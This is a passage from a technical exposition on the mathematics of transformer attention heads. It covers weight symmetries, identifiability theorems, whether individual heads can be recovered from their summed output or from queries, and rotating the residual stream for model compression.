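The rank of the value-output matrices is a second obstacle to mixing heads. Each $B_h$ has rank at most $d_k$, which is 64 in BERT-base, while $1.5B_1 - 0.5B_2$ usually has rank 128. This combination fits into one head only if the original heads overlap enough in what they read or write. The limit on rank would be the main protection against mixing in linear attention, a variant without the softmax, because its patterns are $X G_h X^T$ and a weighted sum of them has the same form. The softmax therefore helps distinguish the original heads from mixtures of them, as non-Gaussian distributions help distinguish the original factors from their mixtures.

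### When the function fixes the heads

These arguments rule out one kind of mixture, whereas a proof has to cover every possible rewriting. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, provide one for a single attention layer without biases. They first consider heads whose contributions cancel. Suppose that

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{softmax}\left(X G_h X^T\right) X B_h = 0$$

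for texts of every length and for every possible $X$, with the factor $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ absorbed into $G_h$. If the matrices $G_h$ are all different, then every $B_h$ must be zero.

If two layers compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives a combined layer with twice as many heads and an output of zero. By the theorem, any head whose query-key matrix does not appear in the other layer must have a value-output matrix of zero. So every head with a nonzero value-output matrix has the same query-key matrix as a head in the other layer, and the two cancel only if their value-output matrices are also equal. When two products of full rank are equal, their factors can differ only by an invertible matrix, which gives the matrices $M$ and $N$ from before.

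The full theorem needs some assumptions:

- The head size is no larger than the width of the residual stream.
- In both layers, every query-key matrix and value-output matrix has the full rank that the head size allows.
- Within each layer, no two heads have the same query-key matrix.

Two layers then compute the same function if and only if we can turn one into the other by reordering heads and changing coordinates inside them. Mathematicians write this set of changes as the group

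$$\mathcal{S}_H \times \mathrm{GL}(d_k)^H \times \mathrm{GL}(d_k)^H$$

where $\mathcal{S}_H$ contains the possible orders of the heads and $\mathrm{GL}(d_k)$ contains the invertible $d_k \times d_k$ matrices. Tran, Bui and colleagues state the result in a form that does not assume equal numbers of heads, so the function also fixes how many heads there are.

Wang and Wang derive the same group under similar conditions. They tested it on trained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Weight changes in the group preserved the models' outputs to machine precision, while changes outside it caused large errors. The test confirms that the listed changes work, but it could not have found a symmetry that nobody tried, so the claim that the list is complete depends on the proof.

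Tran, Vo and colleagues summarize the first theorem as "each individual head plays its own unique role". This is true in the sense that the other heads in the layer could not reproduce a head's contribution on all inputs. The theorem determines how much each head contributes, but two heads can still write the same concept, for instance when they collect it from different tokens.

### Heads with equal attention patterns

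The assumption that all query-key matrices differ is essential. Suppose we move some matrix $C$ from the value-output matrix of head 2 to that of head 1. The layer's total then changes by

$$A_1 X (B_1 + C) + A_2 X (B_2 - C) - A_1 X B_1 - A_2 X B_2 = (A_1 - A_2) X C$$

If the two heads have the same query-key matrix, their attention patterns are equal and the change is zero. We can then choose any $C$ that keeps both heads within the rank limit. When $B_1 + B_2$ has rank at most $d_k$, we can replace $B_1$ with $B_1 + B_2$ and $B_2$ with zero, so that head 2 contributes nothing to the output.

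The earlier example used an idle head to split another head's contribution into shares of 0.3 and 0.7. The formula in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* also allows shares below 0 or above 1. For example, one head can write 5 times the original contribution and the other −4 times. Their sum is unchanged, but a measure of how strongly the first head writes a concept direction is now five times as large, and a larger share would increase it further. One head can also write the part of the contribution along a French direction while the other writes the rest.

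Idle heads are also the reason for the assumption about rank. If $B_h$ is zero, the layer's output doesn't depend on where the head attends, so any query-key matrix for that head gives the same function.

Tran, Vo and colleagues argue that their assumptions hold in practice because training starts from random weights. Two trained heads are indeed very unlikely to be exactly equal. They are more likely to be nearly equal, and the formula above shows that the function then changes only slightly when one head takes over part of another's work. The patterns can also be nearly equal on a particular set of texts even though the query-key matrices differ. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a standard model with 15 billion parameters gave on average 46.7% of its attention to the first token. If two heads attend almost only to the first token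 on the texts a researcher has chosen, those texts provide little evidence about how the heads divide their work, though the heads might be easy to tell apart on other texts.

### Architectures that leave less freedom

Most recent language models differ from the standard attention layer, and several of the differences make head coordinates less arbitrary. Rotary position encoding is one of them. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score between tokens $m$ and $n$ becomes

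$$x_m W_Q^h R_{m-n} (W_K^h)^T x_n^T$$

where $R_{m-n}$ contains the rotations for the distance between them. A change of coordinates now puts $M R_{m-n} M^{-1}$ in the middle, so it preserves the scores only if $M$ commutes with the rotations for every distance. The pairs rotate at different speeds, which prevents $M$ from mixing them. Within each pair, $M$ can only rotate and rescale. This leaves $d_k$ free numbers where there used to be $d_k^2$, or 128 where there used to be 16,384 for heads of size 128.

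Tran, Bui and colleagues proved that, under assumptions like those of the earlier theorem, no other changes to the query and key weights leave the layer's function unchanged. A claim about one pair of query and key coordinates is therefore meaningful in a model with rotary encoding, because each pair rotates at its own speed. Rotary encoding does not act on the values or the output projection, so the same changes to their weights are possible as without it. The older sinusoidal encoding adds a fixed vector to each token before attention and does not change the analysis.

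Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) shows that each group has only one $M$ and one $N$, because a change to a shared matrix requires a matching change in every head of the group. Llama-2-70B has 64 heads of size 128 in 8 groups. Morrow calculates that, for queries and keys, this grouping reduces the free numbers in a layer from 1,048,576 to 131,072. The model's rotary encoding reduces them to 1,024. Grouping also makes coordinates comparable between heads of the same group. Coordinate 17 in each of these heads mixes the same value coordinate from different tokens, although the choice of that coordinate is still a convention.

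*GaugeQuant* (2026) describes a method for storing weights with fewer bits. The method searches for a rotation of the values that reduces the harm from rounding, and applies the same rotation to all heads in a group. Before rounding, the rotated model computes exactly the same function as the original. Because the rotation changes the coordinates, a list of interesting head coordinates for the original model would be useless for the compressed one. The method does not rotate queries or keys, because rotary encoding allows too few rotations there to help.

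Gates can limit which changes of a head output's coordinates leave the layer's function unchanged. Qiu and colleagues multiply each coordinate by a number between 0 and 1, which the layer computes from the current token. If $y$ is the head output at a token and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of gate values, the head's contribution is $y D W_O^h$. Changing coordinates gives $y N D N^{-1} W_O^h$, which is the same for all gate values only if $N$ is diagonal. We can still rescale the coordinates, or reorder them together with their gates, but we can't mix them. In this respect they are similar to neurons. This makes it possible for single coordinates to carry concepts, but does not show that they do.

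A simpler version uses one gate for the whole head. A single number commutes with every matrix, so the coordinates stay as arbitrary as before. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 6.026 without gates to 5.792 with one gate per head and 5.761 with one per coordinate. One gate per head therefore gave most of the improvement without fixing the coordinates. They also tried normalising the length of each head output, which lowered perplexity to 5.847. With that design, only rotations and an overall rescaling leave the function unchanged, which brings the head close to the classical factor model.

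| Design | Freedom in queries and keys | Freedom in values and output projection |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | any invertible matrix per head | any invertible matrix per head |
| Rotary position encoding | rotation and scaling of each coordinate pair | any invertible matrix per head |
| Grouped-query attention | one invertible matrix per group | one invertible matrix per group |
| One gate per coordinate | as in standard attention | reordering and scaling of coordinates |
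| One gate per head | as in standard attention | any invertible matrix per head |
| Normalised head outputs | as in standard attention | rotation and overall scaling |

### Descriptions that need no head coordinates

Researchers can avoid the problem of coordinates by describing a head with quantities that $M$ and $N$ do not affect. The products $G_h$ and $B_h$, which Kim calls the gauge-invariant objects of a head, are the obvious candidates. Any number computed from these products is also unaffected by $M$ and $N$. Bento suggests giving each head a signature made up of several such numbers, including the eigenvalues of the query-key matrix and the singular values of the value-output matrix. With rotary encoding, a full description needs one query-key matrix for every distance between tokens.

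A head can be described more coarsely by the subspace it can write to, which is spanned by the rows of $W_O^h$. Multiplying by $N^{-1}$ mixes these rows but doesn't change the subspace. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compares the subspace one head writes to with the subspace a later head reads from by adding up the squared cosines of the angles between them. In GPT-2 small, this sum ranges from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 64 for identical ones, and would be about $64^2/768 = 5.3$ for two random subspaces.

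They tested the measure on a two-layer model containing induction heads, which depend on earlier heads that attend to the previous token. It gave high scores to only two pairs of heads, each pairing one of the two strongest previous-token heads with the strongest induction head. An older measure by Elhage and colleagues, based on the products $G_h$ and $B_h$, gave a high score to only one of these pairs and noisier scores to the other pairs in the model.

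Neither measure depends on the coordinates used inside heads, yet the two often give different answers about which heads belong together. Over all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the rank correlations between the measures were between 0.84 and 0.89. Among the pairs that either measure placed in its top 3%, the correlations were between −0.25 and 0.19. The older measure gives more weight to directions that a head amplifies strongly, while the newer one weights all directions in a subspace equally. The symmetries of attention provide no reason to prefer either choice.

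Neither products nor subspaces supply individual directions that could stand for concepts. The singular value decomposition does. It writes the query-key matrix as $G_h = U \Sigma V^T$, where the columns $u_r$ of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors, as are the columns $v_r$ of $V$, and $\Sigma$ contains nonnegative strengths $\sigma_r$. Apart from the factor $1/\sqrt{d_k}$, the score between two tokens becomes

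$$x_i G_h x_j^T = \sum_r (x_i u_r)\, \sigma_r\, (x_j v_r)$$

Each term measures the attending token along one direction and the token it attends to along another. If the nonzero strengths are all different, these directions are unique up to a shared sign. But uniqueness alone does not make them concepts. Harshman and Lundy's objection to principal components applies here too, since there is no known general reason to expect concepts to be perpendicular.

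Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, investigated when a head's singular vectors coincide with features, by which they mean directions that represent a concept and have some function in the model. They trained a toy model to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, and trained an attention head to attend when one chosen feature was present in the first token and another in the second. After training, the head had a single large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors pointed along the chosen features. The features had also moved during training, so that the chosen ones became perpendicular to all the others.

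They proved that this alignment is exact for one pair of features if the features spread evenly in all directions. Otherwise the singular vectors point along a version of the features corrected for their correlations. To test how much this matters, they estimated the unevenness in GPT-2 and built similar amounts into the toy model. The average cosine between singular vectors and features stayed above 0.75 (1 is perfect alignment).

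In a larger experiment with 100 features and 20 pairs for the head to recognize, the singular vectors again matched the features. Each pair had a different importance, from 26 down to 7. This matters because the decomposition no longer selects particular directions when strengths are equal. If $\sigma_1 = \sigma_2$, we can rotate $u_1$ and $u_2$ together with $v_1$ and $v_2$ by the same angle without changing $G_h$.

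In real language models, nobody has a list of the true features to compare with the singular vectors. Franco and colleagues therefore tested a consequence of alignment. If the singular vectors align with the features, and a head attends to a token because of a few features, then only a few terms in the sum above should be large. They examined heads in Pythia-160M that earlier work had linked to the task of completing a sentence with the right name. One to four singular vectors were typically enough to account for a head's preference for a token over the alternatives. When they rotated the singular vectors at random and kept the singular values, a few vectors were no longer enough. The largest terms often came from small singular values, so a few dominant singular values cannot explain the result.

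This is good evidence that singular vectors are better axes than random ones for these heads, but weaker evidence that each vector stands for one concept. Some heads needed many terms, and Franco and colleagues acknowledge that a singular vector could reflect a direction common to many features. The results also concern query-key matrices, which determine where a head attends. To claim that a head writes a concept, we would need similar evidence for value-output matrices.

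Singular vectors also depend on lengths and angles in the residual stream. Layer normalisation multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, and researchers often fold these factors into $W_Q^h$ and $W_K^h$ before analysing a head. Folding leaves the model's function unchanged but generally changes $G_h$ and its singular vectors. Researchers who report singular vectors therefore have to specify how they treated the normalisation.

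### From one layer to a whole network

The theorems about attention layers assume that an observer can feed any matrix $X$ into the layer and see the layer's own output. In a complete network, $X$ comes from the layers below and does not take every value. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the average of a token's vector, so the numbers in each row of $X$ sum to zero. With the learned factors folded into the weights, we can add the same number to every entry in a column of $W_K^h$ without changing $X W_K^h$. This changes the query-key matrix but not the network's behaviour.

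Bento notes a related weakness in the positional invariant described earlier. The invariant responds to weight changes that shift all of a query's scores equally, even though the softmax cancels such shifts. According to Bento, the usual penalty on large weights should keep the weight components that cause these shifts small in trained models.

Later layers can allow further changes of weights, including moving a head to another layer. Suppose that no other component uses a head's output until after the next attention layer, and that the information the head reads is unchanged at that layer. Apart from the effects of normalisation, an unused head in the next layer could then produce the same output, and it would be impossible to tell from the network's outputs which of the two layers contained the head.

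Wang and Wang describe the symmetries of a full model as the product of the symmetries of its layers. This list can be complete only if the coordinates of the residual stream are held fixed, because rotating the residual stream changes all the layers together. According to Tran, Bui and colleagues, nobody had yet found all the symmetries across the layers of a deep model. Nguyen and Montúfar have since given a condition, compositional identifiability, under which complete results for single layers carry over to networks built from them. They apply their framework to attention, polynomial networks and deep linear networks, which leaves out much of a language model.

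The gap is less serious for a researcher who can record the activations at every layer. She can require a rewriting to preserve each layer's input and output as well as the network's final answer, and the single-layer theorems then cover everything except the restrictions on $X$. A researcher who sees only the final answers has no comparable guarantee.

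## Recovering individual heads from their sum

A layer's function usually determines its heads, but later layers receive only the sum of the heads' contributions, added to what the residual stream already held. Two papers from 2026 appear to disagree about whether it is possible to separate this sum into its parts. In April, Cirrincione presented a theorem that no later linear map can recover one head's contribution from the sum. In August, Kim and Kim (2026) showed in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* how to recover every head of a layer by observing only one number per input.

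### Inverting the output projection

The theorem is about an observer who sees the sum $S = \sum_h Y_h W_O^h$ and applies one fixed matrix to it. Cirrincione also calculates that 704 dimensions per token remain ambiguous in BERT-base (64 for each of the 11 other heads), or 360,448 for a text of 512 tokens.

But BERT-base's output projection is a square matrix, and almost all square matrices are invertible. If $W_O$ is invertible, we can recover a contribution in three steps. Multiplying $S$ by $W_O^{-1}$ gives the joined head outputs. We then replace every block except that of head $h$ with zeros, and multiply by $W_O$ again. Let $E_h$ be the diagonal matrix with ones in the positions of head $h$ and zeros elsewhere. Then

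$$S\, W_O^{-1} E_h W_O = Y_h W_O^h$$

The fixed matrix $P_h = W_O^{-1} E_h W_O$ works for every input, so it is the kind of map that the theorem rules out.

Take two heads of size 1 in a residual stream of width 2, and let the rows of $W_O$ be $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. If the head outputs are 3 and 2, the contributions are $(3, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$, and their sum is $(5, 2)$. The inverse of $W_O$ has rows $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$, so

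$$(5, 2)\, W_O^{-1} = (5 - 2,\; 2) = (3, 2)$$

Keeping only the 3 and multiplying by $W_O$ gives $(3, 0)$, the contribution of head 1. Keeping only the 2 gives $(2, 2)$, the contribution of head 2.

The proof requires two different head outputs that give the same contribution, but none exist. The block $W_O^h$ is 64 × 768 and has rank 64, so it maps different head outputs to different contributions. The error is to infer that such outputs exist because the rank is smaller than the width of the residual stream, 768. The low rank only means that the head cannot write every possible vector. Even if two such outputs did exist, exchanging one for the other would leave the contribution unchanged, so recovery could still be possible.

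The figure of 704 is the number of coordinates in the other heads' outputs. The sum constrains these coordinates, since it provides 768 equations for the 768 unknown coordinates across all heads. Cirrincione defines the ambiguity as the set of head outputs that add up to zero after projection. When $W_O$ is invertible, only outputs that are all zero do this, so the ambiguity has dimension 0 by his definition. His proof also notes that exactly one set of head outputs fits a given sum.

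He also reports a numerical test in which he changed the coordinates inside each head of a layer with random weights. The layer's output stayed the same to within rounding error, which he lists as confirming the theorem. However, these changes don't alter any head's contribution, so the test provides no evidence about whether an observer can recover the contributions.

Alongside his concession that the projection is generically invertible, Cirrincione defends a weaker claim: nobody can assign a recovered component to a head without keeping the head's coordinates or "fixing a gauge". This is true of the head output $Y_h$, which depends on the choice of coordinates. It isn't true of the contribution. Let $N$ be a matrix that changes coordinates inside every head without mixing heads. It replaces $W_O$ with $N^{-1} W_O$, and $P_h$ becomes

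$$W_O^{-1} N E_h N^{-1} W_O = W_O^{-1} E_h W_O$$

because $N$ commutes with $E_h$. The observer therefore doesn't need any particular coordinates, only the subspace that each head writes to.

In the invertible case, the theorem shows only that recovering the heads' outputs requires information about $W_O$. Without it, the vector $(5, 2)$ could also be the sum of $(5, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, from two heads that write along the axes. A later layer has no direct access to $W_O$, but its weights were trained together with $W_O$ and could come to match it. In the example, a neuron with input weights 1 and −1 computes $5 - 2 = 3$, the output of head 1.

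The theorem's conclusion does hold when the joined head outputs are wider than the residual stream. Suppose a third head in the example writes along $(0, 1)$. Adding 1, −1 and 1 to the three head outputs changes all three contributions but leaves the sum the same. Qwen3-4B has 32 heads of size 128, so its output projection maps 4,096 numbers to 2,560. Even an observer who knows $W_O$ can't recover at least 1,536 dimensions per token from the sum.

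### How accurate the inversion is

An exact inverse can be useless in practice if it magnifies small errors. Suppose the rows of $W_O$ are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0.01)$, so that the two heads write in nearly the same direction. Head outputs of 3 and 2 then give the sum $(5, 0.02)$. If rounding changes this to $(5, 0.03)$, the inversion returns 2 and 3, so an error of 0.01 in the sum changes each head's recovered output by 1.

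The outputs of real attention layers barely vary along many directions. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected 10 million attention outputs from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and computed their singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary along a set of perpendicular directions. Only 74.7% of these values were larger than 1% of the largest one, whereas for the MLP outputs and the residual stream, all were. The 1% threshold is roughly the resolution of bfloat16, a number format many language models use, so rounding could seriously distort an inversion in the remaining quarter of the directions.

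Wang and colleagues also report the effective rank of the outputs. They divide the singular values by their total, take the entropy of the resulting fractions, and raise $e$ to that power. If all the singular values are equal, the effective rank equals the number of dimensions. Singular values of 1 and 0.01 give an effective rank of only 1.06, although the outputs vary in both directions. A low effective rank therefore suggests that recovery may be inaccurate, but it doesn't show that $W_O$ has no inverse.

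Effective ranks in the middle layers of several models:

| Model and text | Width | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, mostly English | 768 | 515 | 703 | 656 |
| Pythia-160M, mostly English | 768 | 434 | 594 | 662 |
| Pythia-2.8B, mostly English | 2,560 | 1,670 | 2,252 | 2,327 |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 4,096 | 2,356 | 3,558 | 3,140 |
| Qwen3-8B, program code | 4,096 | 2,410 | 3,495 | 2,000 |

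A weak direction can arise because heads write to overlapping subspaces, as in the last example, or because one head writes weakly in a direction of its own. Only the overlap makes the heads' contributions hard to separate. If the rows of $W_O$ are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.01)$, the contributions are the two coordinates of the sum, so an error of 0.01 in the sum remains an error of 0.01 in the contributions. Errors are magnified more when the angles between the heads' subspaces are smaller.

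Wang and colleagues suggest overlap between heads as an explanation. To support it, they split the variance along each direction into a factor from the joined head outputs and a factor from $W_O$, and find that $W_O$ further weakens the directions that are already weak. But this split depends on the coordinates inside the heads. Multiplying a head's output by 10 and dividing its block of $W_O$ by 10 leaves the layer's function unchanged but moves a factor of 100 in the variance from $W_O$ to the head output. A better test would first choose coordinates in which the rows of each block are perpendicular and have length 1, so that the singular values of $W_O$ depend only on the angles between the heads' subspaces. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that the effective rank of $W_O$ falls in the late layers of pretrained models, but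 effective rank also depends on the coordinates inside the heads.

The weak directions have little effect on a model's predictions. In Llama-3.1-8B, keeping only the strongest 39.1% of the attention output's dimensions recovered over 99% of the prediction quality lost when the whole output was removed. But the weak directions can still be decisive for attribution, because when two heads write in nearly the same direction, almost all of their sum lies along that direction, and only the tiny remainder shows which head supplied it.

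### Adding the residual stream

The MLP and the later layers receive $x + S$ rather than $S$ alone, where $x$ is the token's vector before the attention layer. Suppose that the observer in the first example sees $(5, 2)$ but does not know $x$. Then $x$ could be $(0, 0)$ with head outputs 3 and 2, or $(4, 1)$ with head outputs 0 and 1. If $x$ can be anything, every combination of head outputs is possible, and no map can separate them. Cirrincione is right that the MLP receives only this mixture. The observer also generally cannot look for the heads in directions that the residual stream leaves empty, because the stream usually fills most of the available dimensions.

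In a real network, though, $x$ and $S$ both depend on the text, and a nonlinear method could exploit the connection. Cirrincione leaves nonlinear recovery as an open question, but for observers who know all the weights, an earlier result answers it in principle. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in language models that read from left to right, different texts almost surely produce different internal vectors. For any two texts, the distance between the vectors is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that random initialization has zero probability of choosing. Some weights do separate the two texts, so the second case holds. The paper also proves that gradient descent does not move the weights into this set, and it reports billions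 of comparisons across six models in which no two texts had the same vector.

The SipIt algorithm uses the vectors at all positions of one layer to reconstruct the text. At each position in turn, it tries tokens from the vocabulary until the model produces the observed vector. An observer who has the text can then rerun the model and record every head's contribution. The proof doesn't cover rounded weights, and the search takes time. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a follow-up study of GPT-2, also treats efficient computation as the remaining difficulty. The information about each head is therefore still present after the heads' outputs are added to the residual stream, but later layers may be unable to use it because they cannot rerun the model.

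### Recovering the heads from queries

The methods so far require the weights, but Kim and Kim consider an observer who doesn't have them. She can feed any sequence of vectors into a single attention layer, and for each sequence she sees one number, computed from the layer's output at the last token. The theorem by Tran, Vo and colleagues instead assumes that she sees the full output at every token, for texts of every length. Kim and Kim prove that these numbers, for all sequences of three tokens, are enough to determine the heads, once heads with equal query-key matrices have been merged. They also give an algorithm for finding the heads, but it needs longer sequences.

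Write $G_h$ for the query-key matrix, with the factor $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ included. Because the observer sees one number, the value-output matrix reduces to a column $b_h$, and a token $x$ supplies the value $x b_h$. The observer chooses two vectors $q$ and $u$ and submits the token $q + u$ followed by $m$ copies of $q$. The last token is $q$, so in head $h$ each copy has the score $q G_h q^T$, and the first token's score is higher by $q G_h u^T$. Let

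$$r_h = \exp(q G_h u^T), \qquad c_h = u b_h$$

After the softmax, the first token has the weight $r_h / (m + r_h)$ and the copies share the rest. All tokens supply at least $q b_h$, and the first supplies $c_h$ in addition, so the head returns

$$q b_h + \frac{c_h r_h}{m + r_h}$$

If the observer submits $q$ by itself, the layer returns $\sum_h q b_h$. Subtracting this leaves

$$R(m) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{c_h r_h}{m + r_h}$$

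A residual connection would make no difference, because the last token is $q$ in both queries and its own vector cancels in the subtraction.

The heads are still added together, but they respond differently to the number of copies. A head with a large $r_h$ keeps attending to the first token when there are many copies, while a head with a small $r_h$ soon loses it among them. Suppose there are two heads with $r = (2, 0.5)$ and $c = (1, 1)$. The observer sees only

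$$R(1) = 1, \quad R(2) = 0.7, \quad R(3) \approx 0.543, \quad R(4) \approx 0.444$$

She knows that two fractions of this form add up to

$$R(m) = \frac{p_1 m + p_0}{m^2 + q_1 m + q_0}$$

Multiplying both sides by the denominator turns the four observations into four linear equations. Their solution is

$$R(m) = \frac{2.5m + 2}{m^2 + 2.5m + 1}$$

The denominator is zero at $m = -2$ and $m = -0.5$, so $r_1 = 2$ and $r_2 = 0.5$. Comparing numerators gives $2c_1 + 0.5c_2 = 2.5$ and $c_1 + c_2 = 2$, so $c_1 = c_2 = 1$.

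In general, $2H$ observations are enough to recover $H$ heads with different $r$ values and nonzero $c$ values. If two such fractions $P_1/Q_1$ and $P_2/Q_2$ agreed at $2H$ points, the polynomial $P_1 Q_2 - P_2 Q_1$ would have $2H$ zeros. Its degree is at most $2H - 1$, so it is zero everywhere and the fractions are equal.

Each choice of $q$ and $u$ gives an unordered list of heads, and the observer has to match the lists. She can do this because $\log r_h$ is linear in $u$. Suppose the logarithms are 0.7 and −0.7 for $u_1$, and 0.2 and 0.5 for $u_2$. If she finds 0.9 and −0.2 for $u_1 + u_2$, then 0.7 belongs with 0.2 and −0.7 with 0.5, since the other pairing would give 1.2 and −0.5. Sums of different $q$ vectors work in the same way. Once the lists are matched, linear equations give $G_h$ and $b_h$ for every head. If the layer returns a vector, repeating the last step for each coordinate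 gives the full value-output matrix.

For tokens of dimension $d$, the algorithm needs exactly

$$4Hd^2 - 2H + 1$$

queries, each at most $2H + 1$ tokens long. With random choices of $q$ and $u$ and exact arithmetic, it succeeds with probability one. For 8 heads and $d = 64$, that means 131,057 queries to find 33,280 numbers. A layer as large as BERT-base's would require about 28 million. An observer who knows only an upper limit on the number of heads can use the limit in place of $H$. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026), which came out earlier in the year, had shown that queries determine several heads if the heads occupy perpendicular subspaces. An observer can then choose inputs to which only one head responds. Kim and Kim don't need this assumption.

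The algorithm needs extremely precise outputs from the layer. With outputs accurate to 180 digits, it recovered all heads in every test. With standard double precision, about 16 digits, it recovered random layers with $d = 3$ in 99 of 100 runs for two heads, 1 of 100 for four heads, and none for eight. A run counted as a success if the error in the recovered weights was below 0.01. The rounding affected only the layer's outputs, so more careful calculation afterwards could not have prevented the failures.

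Some of the difficulty is specific to this algorithm, but Kim and Kim also prove that no method can avoid difficulty when heads are nearly equal. Suppose tokens are single numbers between −1 and 1, so query-key matrices and values are also single numbers. In one layer, the two heads have query-key numbers 0 and 0.001, and in another they have 1 and 1.001. In both layers, the first head has value 1 and the second −1, so the heads almost cancel and the output is always within 0.001 of zero. An observer whose readings can be wrong by 0.001 might read only zeros from either layer and be unable to tell them apart, although their query-key numbers differ by 1. With exact readings, the two layers are distinguishable.

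The guarantees also apply only to shallow models. Kim and Kim extend the method to a transformer with one attention layer followed by an MLP without biases that uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They remove the effect of the ReLU by submitting a sequence $X$ and then $-X$ and subtracting the results, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$. This subtraction doesn't work for a stack of layers with normalisation. The algorithm also needs to submit arbitrary vectors, but someone using a language model can submit only tokens from its vocabulary. The method therefore shows that an outside observer can sometimes recover heads from their sum, but it isn't a practical way to extract them from a large model.

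### When a head's output does not determine its attention

An older result is easy to confuse with these. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) found that the output of one head, on one text, often doesn't determine how much attention the head paid to each token. Suppose a head of size 1 reads the values 0, 1 and 2 from three tokens. The attention weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 1, and so do 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

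A head output of size $d_k$ gives $d_k$ equations for the weights, and the condition that they sum to one gives another. If a text has $n > d_k + 1$ tokens, at least $n - d_k - 1$ dimensions of the weights therefore remain free. For BERT-base and a text of 512 tokens, that is 447 dimensions. Brunner and colleagues therefore propose "effective attention", which removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In BERT's middle layers, heads appear to attend strongly to the marker that separates sentences, but this pattern disappears in effective attention.

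In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out a gap in the proof: Brunner and colleagues did not check whether the head could produce the alternative weights from queries and keys of limited size. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than the earlier proof suggested, though still not always unique.

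This ambiguity concerns how one head distributes its attention over tokens, whereas the sum over heads raises the question of which head contributed what. Someone who knows the query and key weights can compute the attention pattern directly, so the pattern itself is not ambiguous to her. The ambiguity matters when she uses the pattern to explain the head's output. For example, a head may attend strongly to French words yet produce an output that a different attention pattern would also have produced.

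## Rotating the residual stream of a trained model

The weight changes discussed so far leave the coordinates of the residual stream fixed. We can also rotate the stream itself, as long as every layer rotates with it. Engineers do this to compress language models. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved that the rotated model computes the same function as the original.

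### How to rotate a whole model

Let $R$ be a $d \times d$ rotation, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. The aim is a model whose residual stream is $XR$ wherever the original had $X$, and whose predictions are the same. Between the stream and each layer stands a normalisation step. In most recent models this is RMSNorm, which brings each token's vector to a standard length and then multiplies every coordinate by a learned gain:

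$$x \mapsto \sqrt{d}\, \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}\, \mathrm{diag}(\alpha)$$

The first part causes no difficulty. A rotation keeps lengths, so normalising a rotated vector gives the same result as rotating a normalised one:

$$\frac{xR}{\lVert xR \rVert} = \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}\, R$$

The gains are a problem, because they stretch the vector along the existing axes. The procedure therefore removes them first.

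1. Fold the gains into the next weights. Replace every matrix $W$ that reads the normalised vector with $\mathrm{diag}(\alpha) W$, and set the gains to 1.
2. Rotate every matrix that writes to the stream, replacing $W$ with $WR$. These are the embedding matrix, which supplies each token's first vector, the output projection of every attention layer and the last matrix of every MLP. Biases added to the stream rotate in the same way.
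3. Undo the rotation in every matrix that reads from the stream, replacing $W$ with $R^T W$. These are the query, key and value matrices, the first matrix of every MLP and the final matrix, which turns the last vector into scores for the next token.

We can check the result layer by layer. The embedding now outputs $XR$. The next layer's reading matrices cancel the rotation, so everything inside the layer has its old value. If the layer used to add $Z$, it now adds $ZR$, and the stream becomes $XR + ZR = (X + Z)R$. The same happens in every later layer, and then the final matrix cancels $R$.

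Without normalisation, $R$ could be any invertible matrix, as it can be inside a head. RMSNorm restricts it to rotations, the same freedom that factor analysts have. In a model of width 4,096, a rotation still has $4{,}096 \times 4{,}095 / 2 = 8{,}386{,}560$ free parameters.

### Models with LayerNorm

Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of each token's vector from every entry. This removes the vector's component along one direction, $\mathbf{1} = (1, 1, \dots, 1)$. For example, the vector $(3, 1)$ has average 2, and subtracting the average gives $(1, -1)$, with length 1.41. If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, to $(1.41, 2.83)$, the average is 2.12 and the subtraction gives $(-0.71, 0.71)$, with length 1. The two results differ in length, so no later rotation can turn one into the other.

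Subtracting the mean multiplies the vector by $M = I - \mathbf{1}^T\mathbf{1}/d$, with $\mathbf{1}$ written as a row. A rotation $R$ commutes with this subtraction ($RM = MR$) exactly when it sends the mean direction $\mathbf{1}$ to itself or to $-\mathbf{1}$, so LayerNorm allows only these rotations.

*SliceGPT* avoids this restriction by moving the subtraction into the writing matrices. Multiplying each of them by $M$ gives every vector in the stream a mean of zero. LayerNorm's subtraction then has no effect, so RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm, and any rotation becomes possible.

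The conversion changes each head's contribution by subtracting the average of its entries. A contribution of $(3, 1)$ becomes $(1, -1)$, and its length falls from 3.16 to 1.41, although later layers receive the same input after normalisation. The size of a head's contribution in a LayerNorm model is therefore well defined only after this average is removed. Otherwise, a ranking of heads by the size of their contributions could place a head higher because of a component that the rest of the network discards.

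### What happens to the heads

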